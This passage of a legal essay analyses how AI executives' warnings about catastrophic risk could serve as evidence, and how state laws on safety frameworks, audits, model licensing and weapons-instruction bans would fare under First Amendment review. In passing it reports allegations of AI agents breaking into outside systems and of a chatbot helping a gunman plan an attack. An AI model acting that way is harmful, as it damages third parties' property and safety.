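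In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers excluded as hearsay a former OpenAI executive's posts about why he left. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. But she allowed testimony from Helen Toner, a former board member, about an article Toner had helped write. A state that wanted to rely on a resignation at trial would need the person who resigned to testify, though a legislature could read the person's posts.

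A statement can be more credible because it harms the person who made it. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court can admit hearsay from an unavailable witness if the statement was so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. By the same reasoning, an executive's warning about AI is more credible if it could lead to expensive regulation and lawsuits than if it is advertising that attracts investors.

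The state would not need this exception against the company itself, because a party's own statements are generally admissible against it, whether or not they were damaging when made. California could quote Amodei if Anthropic challenged SB 53, or Musk if his company did. Using members' remarks against a trade group would probably be harder. Admitted statements do not decide the case, so the company could still argue that its executive was speculating.

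### The tobacco industry's manufactured doubt

In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research that linked smoking to cancer. Kayser-Bril recounts that they decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became a standard corporate reply. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge found that the major companies had for decades deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

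Unlike the tobacco companies, which had an interest in denying a danger, AI executives are announcing one. Kayser-Bril considers this a new strategy for avoiding regulation, the same aim the tobacco companies had, and observes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. His account could also count in the executives' favor, because companies seldom volunteer that their products might kill everyone. He notes that Meta and YouTube used the older strategy in a 2026 trial over addictive design, where their experts called the evidence of harm too weak. A company can therefore emphasize a distant danger while disputing one that might soon cost it money.

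Internal documents exposed the tobacco companies by showing that executives knew more about the danger than they admitted. If warnings about AI were hype, internal documents should instead show executives less worried in private than they claim to be in public. A court could look for that difference. In *Turner*, the government found useful evidence in an internal cable industry memo with instructions for local systems to make room for an affiliated channel and, if they had no free channel, to "make one free".

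The tobacco case should also make judges careful about calls for more research. Scientists can sincerely want better evidence on AI, and the field has far less of it than epidemiologists had on smoking by the 1960s. But a developer that demands more proof while refusing outsiders access to its models would deserve some suspicion.

### Executives' warnings as evidence against their companies

By September 2026, lawyers were debating whether the warnings could support a lawsuit before any catastrophe happened. The headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* summarized their answer as "not so fast". *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described a more immediate danger for the companies. Product liability depends heavily on whether a harm was foreseeable and whether the company knew about it, and VandeHei and Allen wrote that no industry has documented its foreseeable risks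 as loudly as AI. The companies will probably answer that they warned people often and worked hard to prevent harm.

Foreseeability is easiest to use after an injury. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could quote years of warnings to show that the developer expected such accidents. A suit to prevent a future disaster is much harder, because the plaintiffs must convince a judge that the harm is likely enough to justify an order now.

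Four nonprofits sued five AI companies in a California court in November 2026. According to Swenson, they rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies put people's health at risk and disrupt other people's use of their own property, including their computers. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, and the nonprofits claim they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case is plausible.

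Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the heads of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It adds that "Defendants are not wrong" and that independent experts support their warnings. The warnings can prove what the companies believed, but the plaintiffs need the experts because a judge will also want to know whether that belief is correct. The complaint's account of AI agents that broke into outside systems is stronger evidence of present harm than any of the quotations.

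Another of its examples comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock offering, in which the company warned two days earlier that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies can face liability for misleading investors, so a statement in such a filing deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast. But lawyers list every risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over an omission. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic considers a catastrophe possible, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely one is.

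The companies could defend themselves by calling their executives' warnings exaggerated, but that would concede much of what the hype critics allege. It would also be awkward for any company that has repeated the warnings to investors. It would be safer for the companies to accept that the risk exists and argue that their safeguards are reasonable.

VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push executives to say less, because the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence against themselves. Legislators would then lose a useful source of information, which strengthens the case for laws such as SB 53 that require disclosure and protect employees who report serious dangers. If executives stop warning about catastrophe, a court should not assume they no longer worry about it.

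## One divided record tested under four standards of review

Suppose a state legislature holds two days of hearings on advanced AI and puts four items into its record:

- a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome;
- a forecasting tournament in which AI experts rated extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as superforecasters did;
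- an open letter from eminent researchers who want the world to treat extinction as a priority, and a statement from an equally eminent one who has no such concern;
- an international assessment whose writers found that experts disagree about loss of control, that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, that several developers could not rule out their models helping novices make biological weapons, and that tests before release do not reliably predict a model's behavior afterward.

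All of this resembles real evidence. No witness testified about whether any particular law would work.

The legislature considers four laws. The first requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the second requires them to hire an outside auditor. The third forbids them to release a model without a licence. The fourth forbids them to offer a model that gives users detailed instructions for a weapon capable of mass killing. A developer challenges each law under the First Amendment, and the judge has the same record in each case.

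### A duty to publish a safety framework

A framework describes what a company does with its own product, so a court would probably call it commercial speech, as Judge Bernal did with xAI's training data summaries. The state might then get the lenient *Zauderer* test. But a careful lawyer would prepare for the stricter *Central Hudson* test, which requires the state to show that the harm is real and that the rule materially reduces it.

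The international assessment provides most of the relevant evidence here. The cyberattacks it documents are a real harm, whatever the odds of extinction. The tournament hardly matters, because a low forecast for 2100 does not contradict crimes that have already happened. The state should describe its aim as informing officials and customers, because publishing a framework does that almost by definition, while nothing in the record shows that it prevents attacks.

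The developer would attack the phrase "catastrophic risk", quoting the skeptic's statement and the assessment to argue that the subject is controversial and that the law makes the company adopt the state's view. The state could answer with Sokhansanj and Arnold's suggestion that judges are more suspicious of disclosures that undercut a company's own message than of ones that explain how a product works. A framework mostly describes how careful the company is.

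The developer's own predictions of harm would need support too. When Bernal refused to block the training data law, he faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Some free speech advocates favor such laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in a brief in the same case that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate information about commercial products, as described in its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*.

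The framework law would probably survive, and the pending Ninth Circuit appeal is the main reason for doubt. If that court decides such disclosures are not commercial speech, strict scrutiny would apply, and this record would not satisfy it.

### A mandatory outside audit

Illinois enacted an audit law on July 6, 2026. It goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring developers to retain an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

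Hiring an auditor and opening the files are conduct, so rational basis review should apply. Since the 1930s, public companies have had to let independent accountants check their books. Any one of the four items would satisfy this standard.

A better target for the developer would be any duty to publish the auditor's conclusions. A court would probably apply *Central Hudson* to that duty, because the company might have to publish criticism of itself. Illinois auditors check whether a company follows its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). That makes their findings more factual, which helps the state. But a company with weak standards could pass, so the developer could argue that the audit does little to reduce the danger.

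The audit duty would almost certainly survive. A duty to publish the results would probably survive too, if it covered only whether the company had kept its promises.

### Whether models and their outputs are speech

The standard of review for the licence and the output ban depends on whether AI outputs are protected speech, which the Supreme Court has not decided. Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking. The model has no constitutional rights. The developer did not write the answer, could not have predicted it and may disagree with it. The user asked to get something new, so the answer is no more the user's speech than another person's reply would be. Salib also argues that a company has speech rights only through the people in it, so it has none in the chatbot's answer.

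Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, concludes that AI outputs get only the weaker protection that courts give to listening and to tools for speech, which usually means intermediate scrutiny or something more lenient. He thinks the choice of standard is crucial because effective safety laws must limit what models can output, and laws narrow enough to pass strict scrutiny would provide much less safety.

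In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment can protect AI output without a human speaker because readers have a right to receive it. He cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court relied on recipients' rights to strike down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. He adds that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. In his view, most of the rules under discussion are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny. But his main examples are bans on companion chatbots for minors and on expert advice from AI, so his prediction does not automatically extend to a ban on weapons instructions.

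Both writers accept that readers have a First Amendment interest in AI outputs, but they disagree mainly about how strictly courts should protect it. *Lamont* supports Barthold's position, although the law in that case singled out political ideas, unlike a rule against weapons instructions. His editorial argument is weaker because a developer, unlike a newspaper editor, cannot read the content before it goes out. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody* about choices a company leaves to AI, though Barthold thinks she was wrong.

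*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) also concludes that current doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms. Mei regrets this and wants courts to rebuild the doctrine, so hostility to regulation alone does not explain the conclusion.

Trial judges have been less sure. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's suicide, writing that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties later settled. In August 2026 a California judge held that personalized feeds for minors were not speech, describing them as a "mirror" of the users' own interests (Stanciuc 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The issue has also come up in a suit by a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University (Law360, *Widow Says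 Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Courts may not need to treat all AI outputs the same way. Instructions that a person reads resemble a book. Commands that an AI agent runs on another company's server have no reader, so Barthold's argument about the right to receive information hardly applies to them.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which no one writes or can read. They would protect a model's outputs as the user's speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 essay on California's SB 1047, takes a similar view of weights but agrees with Salib on outputs, though it accepts that a state could not forbid models to criticize the government.

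A developer could reply that researchers share knowledge by publishing weights for others to study and modify. This may not change the result, because courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does, even when they regarded the software as speech.

### A licence before release

Stan describes the nearest real proposal, a Senate draft on unsafe models. Mark and Scher classify a licence as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a speaker needs an official's permission before speaking. Courts allow licensing systems if they have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

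A content-neutral licence may not need all four safeguards, but the state should include them anyway. Safety tests examine what a model writes, so Mark and Scher see a real chance that a court would call the licence content-based. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that export licensing for encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint because it lacked such safeguards, though the court later withdrew the opinion.

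Intermediate scrutiny is the most likely standard. The survey and the assessment would satisfy its first requirement, because a reasonable legislature could conclude from them that the danger is serious. Under *Turner*, the superforecasters' lower figure would not change that result.

The state would have much more trouble showing that a licence reduces the danger without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. Nobody testified that officials can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The only evidence on that point, the assessment's finding that pre-release tests are unreliable, favors the developer. The developer would add that people in the state could still download a comparable model released elsewhere. It could also propose narrower rules, such as giving vetted users access first.

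Even if the licensing law survived, the state would have to justify each refusal with test results for that model. A survey about AI in general would be useless for this.

The Lawfare essay argues that a state may keep a model off the market if the developer cannot make it pass an honest safety test. It compares this to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. The essay would reject a standard that officials had deliberately made impossible to meet. On this record, a judge would struggle to tell which kind of standard a state had adopted, because the experts disagree about whether any test could show that a model is safe.

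The licence is somewhat more likely to fail than to survive on this record, but that prediction deserves little confidence. If the court decided that releasing a model is conduct, the law would survive rational basis review. If it treated refusing a licence like an order against printing a newspaper article, the government would have to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A judge found that standard satisfied in 1979, when a magazine planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but the bomb's destructive power was already known. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one.

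### A ban on weapons instructions

Federal law already makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends, or knows the student intends, to use it for a violent crime. A developer would rarely have that intent or knowledge, so the state's ban goes further.

Strict scrutiny is the most likely standard because the ban depends on what the instructions say, and a person would read them. Preventing mass murder is plainly a compelling interest, but the state also has to prove that models' answers contribute to the danger. The survey, the tournament and the statements concern extinction and do not address whether a model can help a novice make a weapon. Only the assessment does, and its finding that developers could not rule out a danger falls short of proof. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court refused to accept ambiguous evidence for a content-based law.

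The state has two useful precedents, though *Holder* would help the federal government more than the state. In that case, the justices did not require proof that the terrorist groups were planning an attack. Mark and Scher think this reasoning fits AI-assisted biological weapons better than loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract.

In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money. It accepted that public confidence in judges was a compelling interest even though it was hard to prove with documents. The Court also observed that no one denied the interest was genuine. By contrast, this developer would deny that its model adds to the danger.

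The developer would add that textbooks contain the same information, and that the state could reduce the danger with less effect on speech, for instance by requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

The ban would probably fail on this record under strict scrutiny. If Salib is right that a more lenient standard applies, it would probably survive, because it restricts very little legitimate use. A ban on letting AI agents carry out cyberattacks would be much safer legally than this ban under either standard, because it targets conduct.

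### Why doubts about the remedy do more damage

| Law | Most likely standard | Evidence that helps most | Best attack | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* | Assessment, on cyberattacks | "Catastrophic risk" is the state's framing | Survives; fairly confident |
| Outside audit | Rational basis | Any item | Publishing the auditor's opinion is compelled speech | Survives; very confident |
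| Licence | Intermediate scrutiny, with safeguards | Survey and assessment | Tests may not identify dangerous models | Slightly more likely to fail; low confidence |
| Ban on weapons instructions | Strict scrutiny | Assessment, on weapons | No proof that the model adds to the danger | Fails; moderately confident |

If the superforecasters and AI experts agreed on a 3 percent chance of extinction, none of the four results would change. The framework and audit laws survive even with the forecasts in dispute. For the other two, the state would still lack evidence that officials can identify dangerous models, or that a model's answers help novices make weapons.

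Suppose the forecasters still disagree as much as before, but the state adds two studies that both sides accept. In one, novices using an unrestricted model complete far more laboratory steps than novices using either a model with safeguards or only textbooks and search engines. In the other, evaluators correctly identify most of the dangerous models before release. The licence would then probably survive, and the ban would have a fair chance even under strict scrutiny.

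Disagreement over the size of a risk therefore weakens the case for these laws less than disagreement over whether the remedy works. Either a 0.4 percent or a 3 percent chance of human extinction is serious enough to give a state an important interest, so a judge applying intermediate scrutiny need not choose between them. But if a licence cannot identify dangerous models, it restricts speech with no benefit, whichever estimate is right.

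This pattern has limits. Under rational basis review, neither disagreement matters much. The size of the risk matters more when a law imposes a very heavy burden, such as a halt to all advanced development. It also matters if skeptics persuade a court applying strict scrutiny that the danger may not exist.

### Proposals for handling divided records

One possible reform would require legislatures to respond to the main evidence against a law that restricts speech, as federal agencies must respond to significant public comments. The legislature in this example would have to explain why it expects tests to identify dangerous models despite evidence in its own record that they may not, and it might discover the weakness in its reasoning before a judge did.

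In *Legislative Record Review* (2001), William Buzbee and Robert Schapiro criticized the Supreme Court for reviewing Congress's records too much like an agency's. Legislators vote for different reasons, and one committee's written answer may not reflect what other legislators thought. Courts could partly meet this objection by deferring more to a legislature that answers contrary evidence, but not striking down a law only because the legislature didn't answer it.

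A sunset clause would make legislators reconsider a law by ending it on a fixed date unless they renew it. Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws suit newly recognized risks, because legislators can act early and decide again when they know more. A sunset clause would suit the licence, since officials would learn from each application whether their tests work.

Rebecca Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) warned that expiration dates give interest groups repeated chances to lobby. A law can also lapse because legislators are deadlocked, even if the danger has grown. And if a law did prevent a disaster, its opponents could cite the absence of disasters as proof that it was unnecessary.

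Periodic review keeps the law in force while someone checks the evidence. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider new developments every year and recommend changes to some of the law's definitions. Regular updates would help the state answer a claim that its evidence is out of date, since such a claim can defeat a law. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down part of the Voting Rights Act because its formula relied on decades-old data, even though Congress had compiled thousands of pages of evidence before renewing the act in 2006.

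A required review may not happen on time. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years, but the agency has often missed the deadline. An honest review could also conclude that a law does little good, and a challenger would then quote it in court. Officials who expect a lawsuit may therefore write cautious reviews that tell the legislature very little.

None of these reforms would do much to help the state defend the ban on weapons instructions. Strict scrutiny requires the state to have its proof when the developer sues, so a promise to revisit the ban in two years would not be enough.
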